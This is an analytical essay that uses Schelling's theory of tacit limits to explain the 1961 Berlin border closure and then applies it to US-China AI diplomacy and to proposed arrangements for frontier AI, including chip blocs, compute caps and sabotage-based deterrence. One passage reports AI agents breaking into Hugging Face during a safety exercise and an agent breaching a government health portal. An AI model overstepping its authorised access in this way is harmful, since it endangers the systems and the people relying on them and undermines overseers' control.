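Schelling tested his idea on a small and, he admitted, unscientific sample of people. In one puzzle, two commanders had to send troops to a line on a map without talking to each other. Each wanted as much land as possible, but they would clash if their lines overlapped or left a gap. The map showed a river, and 28 people drew their line exactly along it. The other 15 drew 14 different lines. Of the 56 ways to pair those 15 as opponents, only one would have avoided a clash.

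The river worked as a boundary because it stood out, so each commander could expect the other to expect it. It did not have to divide the land fairly. A commander who got the smaller share still accepted it because he could not count on his opponent to settle on any other line.

Schelling thought something similar happens even when people can talk. A bargainer who has been demanding 60 percent can drop to 50 and stay there, but if he drops to 49 the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Limits in war work the same way. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other in battle in the Second World War, and "no gas" was a rule both could follow without discussing it. If they had tried to allow some gas, each would have had to guess how much, where and against whom. Schelling concluded that the terms of a tacit agreement have to differ in kind from the alternatives,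 not just in degree.

Berlin's sector border was a line of this sort. Both sides had used it since 1945, and Kennedy's commitments stopped there.

### Who would have to start the fighting

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops in Berlin could do against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered. Their deaths would make it almost impossible for the American government to stop fighting. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. It left the decision to start a war to Moscow.

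In August 1961 the same reasoning worked against the West. Schelling repeats a story in which Khrushchev says that Berlin is not worth a war. Someone replies that it is not worth one to him either. "No," says Khrushchev, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier." The story may be apocryphal, but the West did face this problem with the wire, which stood on the eastern side, so the West would have had to cross the border to remove it.

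Schelling coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make a rival do something, as opposed to deterrence, which is meant to keep him from starting. A government that wants to deter can put its troops in place and wait. To compel, it has to act first, set a deadline and convince the other side that it will stop once it gets what it asked for. Schelling pointed out that if the garrison had driven into East Berlin, nobody could have told how far it meant to go. Clay's proposed raid would have had this problem. So did Khrushchev's ultimatums, because he was trying to make the Western powers leave. He needed deadlines, and letting them pass probably made the next one less believable.

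Schelling's theory has a worse reputation in cases where governments used force to compel an adversary rather than deter one. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* presumes that the theory helped shape what a senior Pentagon official expected from the bombing of North Vietnam in 1965, although Schelling later denied any direct influence on policy. The garrison in West Berlin was there to deter, which is easier.

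On the Wall, Schelling argued that the Western commitment to the whole city was weak or ambiguous, and that the Soviet leaders probably expected the West to choose the more lenient interpretation of its duty. The minutes of 1 August 1961, which he had no access to, support him, since Khrushchev predicted that the Americans would be satisfied.

### Advancing without attacking

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that a challenger often looks for gaps in the other side's red lines and takes what it can without openly firing on anyone. Its usual method is the fait accompli, a change made so quickly and completely that the other side must accept it or use force to reverse it. Many theories of crises concentrate instead on how governments convince each other that they are willing to fight, which Altman argues challengers often don't try to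 do.

In later research, Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory this way, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). States far less often gained land by threatening its owner into giving it up. In the thesis, Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 had targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. In his new book, he adds that challengers today more often seize small areas and then try to avoid war, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

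This describes August 1961 well. Khrushchev had threatened the Western powers for nearly three years without getting them to withdraw any soldiers from West Berlin. He then closed the border in one night, just outside the area Kennedy had promised to defend.

The statistics are less useful here than the mechanism, because the Soviet Union already controlled East Berlin and seized no land in 1961. Altman's own case studies are the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis. War on the Rocks also objects that most of his cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land or covert infiltration, whereas Berlin was a city of more than three million people with four armies in it.

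His advice on defence applies more directly. In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), he says tripwires are often the best way to deter a fait accompli and cites West Berlin as a precedent. He also warns that a clear public statement is no cure-all and that placing a tripwire can provoke the other side.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war, and any use of force carries a 10 percent risk of war. The expected loss from using force is then 0.10 × 1,000, or 100. The West loses 10 if the border closes and 200 if West Berlin falls. The Soviet Union loses 200 if the GDR collapses and gains 50 if it takes West Berlin.

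Each side will risk a fight only over something worth more than 100 to it. The West therefore defends West Berlin but not the open border. The Soviet Union closes the border but leaves West Berlin alone, because West Berlin is worth only 50 to it and it would lose 100 in a fight. This calculation leaves out the chance of being defeated, which would make force even less attractive.

It is no surprise that these figures produce the historical outcome. It is more useful to change them one at a time.

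| Change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of war falls to 4 percent | Force costs 40, and West Berlin is worth 50 to the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union is willing to fight for West Berlin, and so is the West |
| The risk of war rises to 30 percent | Force costs 300, and West Berlin is worth 200 to the West | The West is no longer willing to start a fight for West Berlin |
| A closed border costs the West 150 | 150 is more than 100 | Both sides are willing to fight over the border |
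| West Berlin is worth 150 to the Soviet Union | 150 is more than 100 | The Soviet Union is willing to attack West Berlin |
| The GDR's collapse costs the Soviet Union 60 | 60 is less than 100 | The Soviet Union closes the border only if it thinks the chance of a Western attack is below 60 percent |

With the original stakes, the line holds when the risk of war is between 5 and 20 percent. Below that range the risk is too low to deter a move against West Berlin, and above it the risk is so high that the West would rather give the city up.

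At a risk of 30 percent, the Western governments might prefer not to fight, but the garrison still helps. Soviet troops would have to attack it to take the city, so Moscow would be accepting an expected loss of 300 for a gain of 50. The garrison helps much less if an East German officer lowers a barrier on the autobahn, because the West then has to use force first and accept an expected loss of 300 to save 200. Khrushchev's plan for the checkpoints was therefore a cleverer threat than an assault on the city.

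How much American signals mattered depends on how much Moscow valued the GDR. If Moscow valued the GDR's survival at 200, closing the border was worth a fight even if the West was certain to resist. If it valued it at only 60, the decision depended on how Moscow expected the West to react. Khrushchev refused Ulbricht for years and agreed when the exodus became disastrous, so closing the border had probably become more important to him. His commanders prepared for war even though he expected the West to tolerate the closure, which also suggests that he valued the GDR highly. American signals may have reassured him without changing his decision.

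The calculation has one serious gap, because it assumes the Soviet Union would take West Berlin all at once. If Moscow took it in twenty slices, each worth 10 to the West, the West would not fight over any one of them and would lose all 200. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines the method in its title as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis. Schelling compares it to a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

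A government can resist by treating each slice as a test of its other promises. Schelling writes that the Americans had to react in one place because otherwise Moscow would not believe they would react in another. A slice too small to fight over on its own may then be worth fighting for. But a government that applies this reasoning to everything will end up fighting over minor issues, so it needs a way to tell which slices matter.

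### Six conditions and the Berlin record

These arguments suggest six conditions under which rivals can keep to a line without signing anything:

1. Each side can secure its minimum on its own ground, so it does not need the other's consent.
2. Both sides can see the line, so they do not cross it by mistake.
3. Crossing the line takes a distinct act, which makes it hard to cross by degrees.
4. Patrons restrain their allies, because an ally with less to lose could start a war for both.
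5. Each side can go on denouncing what it tolerates, so that it doesn't have to disown its other commitments.
6. Both sides fear war enough to give up what lies beyond the line.

The border closure gave the GDR the minimum it needed without taking away the West's. Each side could secure its minimum on territory it already held, since East German police could stop refugees without crossing the border and Western garrisons were already in West Berlin. Of the conditions for a settlement, this one changed most in August 1961. Both sides already feared war and knew where the sector border ran when Khrushchev issued his ultimatums, but the GDR could not survive with the border open. The routes to West Berlin were an exception. The West needed them too, but they crossed East German territory, and Soviet officers were still interfering there in 1962 and 1963.

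Visibility also helped in Berlin, but it does not by itself explain where the line was drawn. The Soviet Foreign Ministry preferred the outer edge of Greater Berlin, which was also clear on any map. Once Khrushchev and Ulbricht had chosen the sector border, Khrushchev insisted on staying exactly behind it. The line was harder to see in the air corridors, where Soviet officers claimed certain altitudes, and at Steinstücken, a village Schelling mentions as a place where the two sides manoeuvred to find out whether the Western commitment applied.

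Unlike an attack on the garrison, a demand for someone's papers was an ambiguous act. Schelling notes that a government can test a commitment this way and, if it meets resistance, claim that a subordinate acted without authority. The Soviet adviser Lazarev gave much the same excuse at Friedrichstrasse on 22 October 1961. American civilians then lost their unchecked entry to East Berlin after disputes over a few cars. The loss of access stopped at the line between civilians and uniformed soldiers, a difference in kind that guards on both sides could recognise at a glance.

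Khrushchev restrained Ulbricht on the most important issues. He rejected the plans for West Berlin's air traffic and never signed the treaty that would have given the GDR control of Allied convoys. But he did not fully control Ulbricht, who had pushed him into closing the border.

On the Western side, the allies often restrained the patron, the United States. Britain opposed even a limited use of tanks at Friedrichstrasse. Rusk described a "dual necessity" in his telegram to Clay of 26 October, published by the State Department: keeping the allies united and building pressure on Moscow against further unilateral action. These aims conflicted whenever pressure required force. The condition fits the record better if it requires only that the most cautious government on each side could block the use of force, whether or not that government was the patron.

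Each government could live with the arrangement while still denouncing it. Rusk could condemn the Wall in public and decline to act against it, and the 1971 agreement let both sides keep their legal views. But Schelling thought the Wall would have embarrassed the United States less if Washington had never made claims about East Berlin that were inconsistent with a wall. Each protest also reminded West Berliners that nobody would enforce the legal right it preserved.

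Both leaders feared war, but each also tried to exploit the other's fear, as Khrushchev had been doing since 1958. Fear keeps a line stable only if each side also believes that staying behind the line will keep it safe. Schelling points out that "one more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if it also implies that stopping will prevent the shot. The game theorist Myerson similarly argues in *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence* that great powers need a reputation for restraint as well as for resolve.

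Rusk gave some of this reassurance on 13 August, when he said the border closure was not aimed at the Western position in West Berlin. Clay weakened it by having soldiers practise tearing down a replica of the Wall. Khrushchev gave less reassurance than Rusk, since he kept demanding that the Western garrisons leave.

### Military strength as a rival explanation

A sceptic could say that military strength explains all of this without any tacit understanding. Soviet divisions surrounded Berlin, so the West could not keep a border open in the Soviet sector. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union could not risk taking West Berlin.

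Military strength explains much of why the arrangement held. In the illustrative calculation, the harm and risk of war depend on military forces, and without them neither side would have had a reason to stop. But Soviet superiority on the ground alone should have given Moscow West Berlin, and American nuclear superiority alone should have discouraged the ultimatums. Together they explain a deadlock, but not where the line ran or why the East Germans closed the border to refugees while still letting Allied soldiers drive through it. The planners also needed some idea of what the other side would tolerate.

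The Soviet Union also built up its long-range nuclear missiles during the 1960s and had largely caught up with the United States by 1971. Moscow still signed an agreement confirming the Western position. If the line had depended on American superiority, Moscow should have pushed harder as that superiority disappeared.

A defender of the military explanation can reply that superiority was never necessary, as long as each side could do the other terrible damage. Schelling similarly argued that the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956, when Soviet troops were crushing a revolt there, because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. In his account, the West did not believe that the Soviet Union was stronger or would suffer less in a war. On this view, once both sides can make war disastrous, where they stop depends on what each of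 them cares about.

The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict that the rivals will leave each other alone. The best evidence for an understanding comes from moments when one side could have gone further and chose not to. Khrushchev rejected Ulbricht's air proposals before any Western government had threatened him over them. At Checkpoint Charlie, Konev matched the American tanks when he could easily have outnumbered them.

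Military strength probably explains more about why the ultimatums ended. Khrushchev gave them up only after he had backed down over Cuba, an island the American navy could surround.

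## What the United States and China tolerate and contest in AI, 2024 to 2026

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a series of meetings and a few written sentences about AI. They had also spent years in dispute over compute, the chips and data centres that AI systems run on. Each government explicitly agrees to some of what the other does, condemns but tolerates some of it, as the West did with the Wall, and openly contests the rest.

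### Human control over nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks and how to govern it globally, and the Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. China had never made the nuclear statement before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

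This agreement is explicit, but neither side gave up much to make it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and that human control was "a good place to start" (Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). The readout doesn't define human control or provide any way to check it. The term covers a president who deliberates for an hour, and arguably also an officer who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation.

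The statement does have one quality Schelling looked for in a limit, because "a human decides" differs in kind from "a machine decides". Two governments that don't trust each other can remember and repeat such a rule. Keeping it has not yet required either government to give up anything it wanted.

### Chips, licences and rented computing power

The two sides have no comparable agreement on chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Washington has since loosened the rules for particular products. By November 2026 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, if the seller had a licence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said it was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should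 involve humans, Bessent says*.

China has made little use of the concession. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, so his estimate of the gap deserves some caution. The low orders fit China's conduct in 2025, when regulators in Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington had also allowed.

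Beijing also has leverage, because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, but suspended the controls a few weeks later under a trade truce. Almost a year after that, the two governments were still working on American complaints about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

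On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures covered data centres in other countries, where Chinese developers can rent time on chips without importing them. Three days later Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen as planned.

Xi's decision to go ahead suggests that Beijing can tolerate American chip controls while protesting against them, roughly as the West treated the closed sector border. But neither side has accepted any particular limit. The sector border stayed where it was, whereas Washington has both tightened and loosened the chip limit, and Beijing is working to make it irrelevant. The H200 is also just one point on a scale of chip performance, so neither government has much reason to expect the limit to stay there.

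### Smuggling, theft and copying

American officials and companies also accuse Chinese actors of getting around the controls by smuggling restricted chips into China, stealing designs or trade secrets, and distilling rivals' models. Distillation means copying a model by training another on its answers.

The evidence of theft and distillation varies in strength. Prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in March 2024 with stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with firms in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but this was a company's claim about a competitor. Distillation is also harder to police than theft, because the copier can use the same public service as any paying customer.

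Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia shortly before the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that spying allegations involved him and a Chinese national, and that the affair brought scrutiny of alleged chip smuggling. Bessent said after the summit that the allegations had not come up when Trump and Xi met. He also said that cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models.

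All of this remains contested. Neither government has publicly said what it would tolerate, and each has good reason to hide what it is doing. But both continued the talks despite the Nvidia allegations, which suggests that they wanted to keep espionage from disrupting diplomacy.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, first in Beijing in May. There they agreed to create intergovernmental bodies on trade and investment, which they activated in September, InfoCom reports. These explicit agreements did not limit AI.

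That September, at the eighth round of economic and trade talks, in the United States, the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the dialogue (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). It was the first only within the trade talks, because officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024. Starting again under the trade talks suggests that the Geneva talks had not become a lasting institution.

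On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council announced the same measures the next day. The two texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese text kept "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

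A difference over names need not do much harm, as with the disputed translation of the 1971 Berlin agreement. A bigger problem is that neither government has said which incidents count or what it would have to disclose. The White House did not say when the channel would open.

Recent accidents show why the definition matters. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If American agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would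 then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He added that the channel would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information sent through it.

Chinese commentators also wanted more detail. Before the November talks, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) reported in the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that Chinese negotiators had run short of time in September and planned to take up specific questions at the next meeting. It argued that the arrangement could not remain a verbal promise, and proposed that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk, then on deadlines for reporting an incident and consequences for failing to report one.

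In the September announcement, the two countries therefore explicitly agreed to talk and to set up a channel. Neither committed to building less powerful systems or to building them more slowly.

### Shenzhen and the dialogue due in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they should be realistic about their differences, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

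Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but it is less well documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

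| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use them | An official summary echoed this |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | "SI Dialogue", with the next exchange by November 2026 | "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November 2026 |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
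| Military operations, November 2026 | A human must take part in any major operation, according to Bessent on television | AI must stay under human control, with no military limits named |

The Shenzhen understanding is hard to classify. If Bessent reported it accurately, Trump and Xi made an explicit but unwritten agreement. If he read more into a general remark about human control, it is an American interpretation that Beijing has not publicly endorsed. Until China confirms the understanding in its own words or changes its military practice, it is weaker evidence than the 2024 statement.

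The agreement also leaves open whether an officer must confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once and leave each strike to software. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machines' recommendations.

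The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the date and were preparing for it within the trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. No available report confirms that it took place, so any outcome is unknown.

### Why neither side wants to stop where it is

Trump has spoken openly about why he doesn't want to slow AI down. Before Xi's visit in September, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said it needed watching. He opposes international rules that would "control or stifle" it.

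His officials also cite security. Bessent says that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, a slowdown would be risky even if Beijing promised one too, because the United States would lose that protection if China cheated. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both governments therefore have good reason not to slow down.

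Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, does not share Trump's view and has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

China would see a pause proposed by Washington differently, because if both countries stopped at their present level, the United States would keep its lead in chips and, by its own officials' account, in models. It would also presumably keep its export controls, which it tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The West German diplomat Alois Mertes made much the same objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

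Chinese officials are open to rules for AI but ask for equal standing in writing them. Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier, a ministry spokesman had said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that relations with Washington should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Yuyuan Tantian also asks that China participate fully and that more countries have a say. These statements contain no accusation that Washington is using safety to stay ahead, but a government would want equal standing if it suspected a stronger rival of writing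 the rules for its own benefit.

For now, each government tolerates the other's work on frontier AI. Washington tries to slow China down by restricting its access to chips, but it has not demanded that Chinese laboratories stop, and Beijing has not demanded that American ones stop. The two governments did not have to negotiate this arrangement, because it does not require either to limit its own work.

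### Taiwan as the new Berlin

The nearest territorial parallel to West Berlin is Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch compared the two in *Taiwan Is the New Berlin* (Foreign Affairs, May 2024). He argues that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy handled the Berlin crisis deftly. He writes that the city's partition was a tragedy for East Germans but also marked the end of the Cold War's riskiest phase. He wants American policymakers to remember how the two superpowers stepped back from war and eventually reached an uneasy détente. In the ChinaTalk interview *Cold War II Grand Strategy*, he said that even a small risk of a Chinese invasion should be reduced as close to zero as possible.

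His dating is too early, since the Cuban missile crisis came after the border closed. If Taiwan follows the Berlin pattern, a dangerous period could come after an apparent settlement as well as before it.

The territory is different too. Ulbricht could act on his own side of the line, but Beijing does not govern Taiwan, so it cannot get what it wants there without the island's consent or an attack. Alperovitch concedes that Taiwan matters more to China than Berlin ever did to the Soviet Union. Kyle Balzer argues in *Taiwan Is No Berlin* that the stakes are higher for the United States as well, and concludes that Washington should broaden its nuclear options in the region, possibly including an arrangement to share weapons with Japan. The same comparison can therefore support caution or a military build-up, depending on which difference the writer stresses.

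Taiwan is closer to a tacit settlement than any of the AI arrangements. Washington moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 but kept opposing a military solution, according to Brookings (2026). Beijing has tolerated American support for the island for more than forty years, though it denounces that support, and Xi counted Taiwan among four "red lines" at Lima in 2024. China also keeps testing the arrangement. In a 2024 exercise, dozens of its warships and fighter jets nearly encircled the island, according to an article by Alperovitch listed in RealClearWorld's *Dmitri Alperovitch*.

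West Berlin had symbolic and political value, but the superpowers did not depend on its factories. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore cut American AI developers off from their main source of new compute. It would also cut off any Chinese companies buying the same chips under licence.

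## What a Berlin-style status quo for frontier AI could look like

American and Chinese developers can race each other without either country moving troops, so a settlement over frontier AI could not simply follow a border on a map. It would have to limit something other than territory, such as which chips each side can buy, how much compute it may use, what its systems can do, or what it will attack.

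Researchers have published plans for the last two arrangements. The first two are partly extrapolated from existing export controls and from advice to the US government. Most of the plans aim to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. Judgments about how well each arrangement fits the Berlin record are inferences from that record and do not appear in the plans.

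### Two blocs divided by chip controls

In the least demanding arrangement, the United States and China would each build AI with their own suppliers. Washington would keep its export controls, give up sales, and accept that China will develop frontier AI anyway. Beijing would protest the controls while it built replacements, and would do without the best chips for years. Either side would breach the arrangement by moving restricted goods between the two countries.

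Company and customs records would reveal some breaches, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

Countries outside both blocs would have to choose a supplier and accept its conditions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It notes that plans built around a club of advanced states risk dividing countries into ranks, as critics say the nuclear regime does.

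Chip controls may not separate the two programmes by much. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, raises this only to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion, which represents better protection of algorithms, raises it to 14.9 months.

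These results suggest that blocking chips while ideas still get through may not delay the follower much. But they depend on an invented scenario in which diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, so they can't show what real chip controls achieve.

The two-bloc arrangement could also make a stricter one harder to reach later. A few factories now produce virtually all high-end AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips fairly easily. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep production concentrated. But the same controls give China a reason to build its own complete chip industry. If it did, inspectors would have two supply chains to watch.

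### Stopping before AI automates AI research

A second arrangement would limit what AI systems can do. Both countries could keep improving their systems but stop before AI could carry out AI research without people. Past that point, each system could help build a better successor. In Gan's example, developers working at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only about 3.

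The nearest published proposal concerns American companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if slowing down becomes necessary, the government should define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not sure the benefits would outweigh the harm. Applying the same threshold to China as well is an extrapolation from their proposal.

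Both governments would give up the fastest route to better systems, along with the military and commercial advantages they expect from it. People elsewhere might have to wait longer for medical advances, but they would also be safer if the feared systems are as dangerous as their critics think.

This limit would be much harder to see than the sector border. Fist and colleagues say AI is already superhuman at many aspects of software development, and researchers can hand their work to it one task at a time. To monitor this, governments would have to rely on testing, company reports, whistleblowers and perhaps inspectors inside the laboratories. Barnett recommends such measures, but a company could still cross the limit by accident because, as Barnett warns, tests often miss important abilities and developers do not know what a system will be able to do before they train it.

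A violation would also be hard to reverse. At Checkpoint Charlie, each side could see the other's tanks leave, but nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of an AI model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training produces many copies across different chips. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If one country built a forbidden system and then destroyed it in good faith, its rival would still have reason to suspect that a copy survived.

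### Stability through the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, relies on threats. It calls this approach Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Hatz's summary, each country would be able to attack the infrastructure its rival needs for advanced AI, and this shared vulnerability could deter both from trying to dominate through superintelligence. The strategy also calls for making the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

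Here, a country would cross the line by trying to gain dominance alone. Its rival would have to detect the attempt, presumably by spying. Each side would give up the security of its own data centres and the hope of winning outright. If deterrence failed, the harm would reach companies, hospitals and foreign governments that used the same data centres, and anyone living near one that was physically attacked.

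An arrangement based on the threat of sabotage could be tacit, unlike a treaty, because nobody would have to sign anything. But a government that wants to stop its rival has to strike first, on the rival's territory, a weakness the Western powers would have recognised in August 1961. Unlike the garrison in West Berlin, a sabotage threat leaves the decision to start a war to whichever government feels threatened. That government would also have to decide which training run was too large, even though each might be only slightly larger than the last.

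Hatz reports that Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This would protect the data centres that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to leave vulnerable, because a more believable threat of retaliation makes the threat of sabotage less believable.

Researchers also disagree about whether governments would attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme, considering preventive conflict likely, and Burdette and colleagues at the other. Part of the disagreement is about what superintelligence could do. To dominate a nuclear power, a country would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest cite Coates, who concludes that this is unlikely for technical reasons.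 A government that agreed with Coates would have much less reason to risk a war over a data centre.

### Lowering a rival's fear of being overpowered

Patell and Guest themselves propose making a preventive attack less tempting. They want the United States to consider convincing its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call this restraint, and it would not require the United States to stop building such systems.

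A promise of restraint faces two problems. First, a penalty that would deter the United States from breaking its word today might do little to deter it once it had a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Second, there is the type shift problem, in which intentions change because new leaders take office or because power changes current leaders.

Some familiar ways of showing good faith therefore fail. Suppose Washington spent a large sum just to prove it was peaceful. An aggressive government would spend the same sum, because it too wants to avoid an attack while its AI is unfinished, and it has even more to gain by waiting. Public promises work somewhat better, since breaking them damages a country's reputation, but a country that dominated everyone else might not care.

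Patell and Guest think a penalty that depends on later behaviour is more promising. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked an adversary, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They admit that nobody knows how many chips this would take, and that a dominant United States might take them back by force. But it would then have to strike the adversary and the host at the same time, which is harder.

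They also suggest steps that need no new technology, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Each step is weak alone, but together they might be enough. An adversary is unlikely to be sure that superintelligence would bring dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that Washington would use this power to destroy other states, so Washington would only have to reduce the adversary's fear below the level at which an attack seems worthwhile.

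The Berlin record supports the aim but suggests that the promise would be hard to believe. Rusk gave up almost nothing when he said on 13 August 1961 that the closure did not threaten the Western position. Khrushchev could believe that the West would stay on its side partly because Soviet divisions stood on the other. An adversary facing a decisive American advantage would lack that protection and have to rely on the promise itself.

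### Compute limits and Plan A

The most detailed proposals would limit the compute that developers use for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using current, safe AI.

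Barnett writes that such a limit would require governments to ban training above a set amount of compute and move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also have to track new chips from the factory, check that nobody used chips for forbidden training, and let their rivals verify all this. Finally, they would have to restrict research that would make the limit useless.

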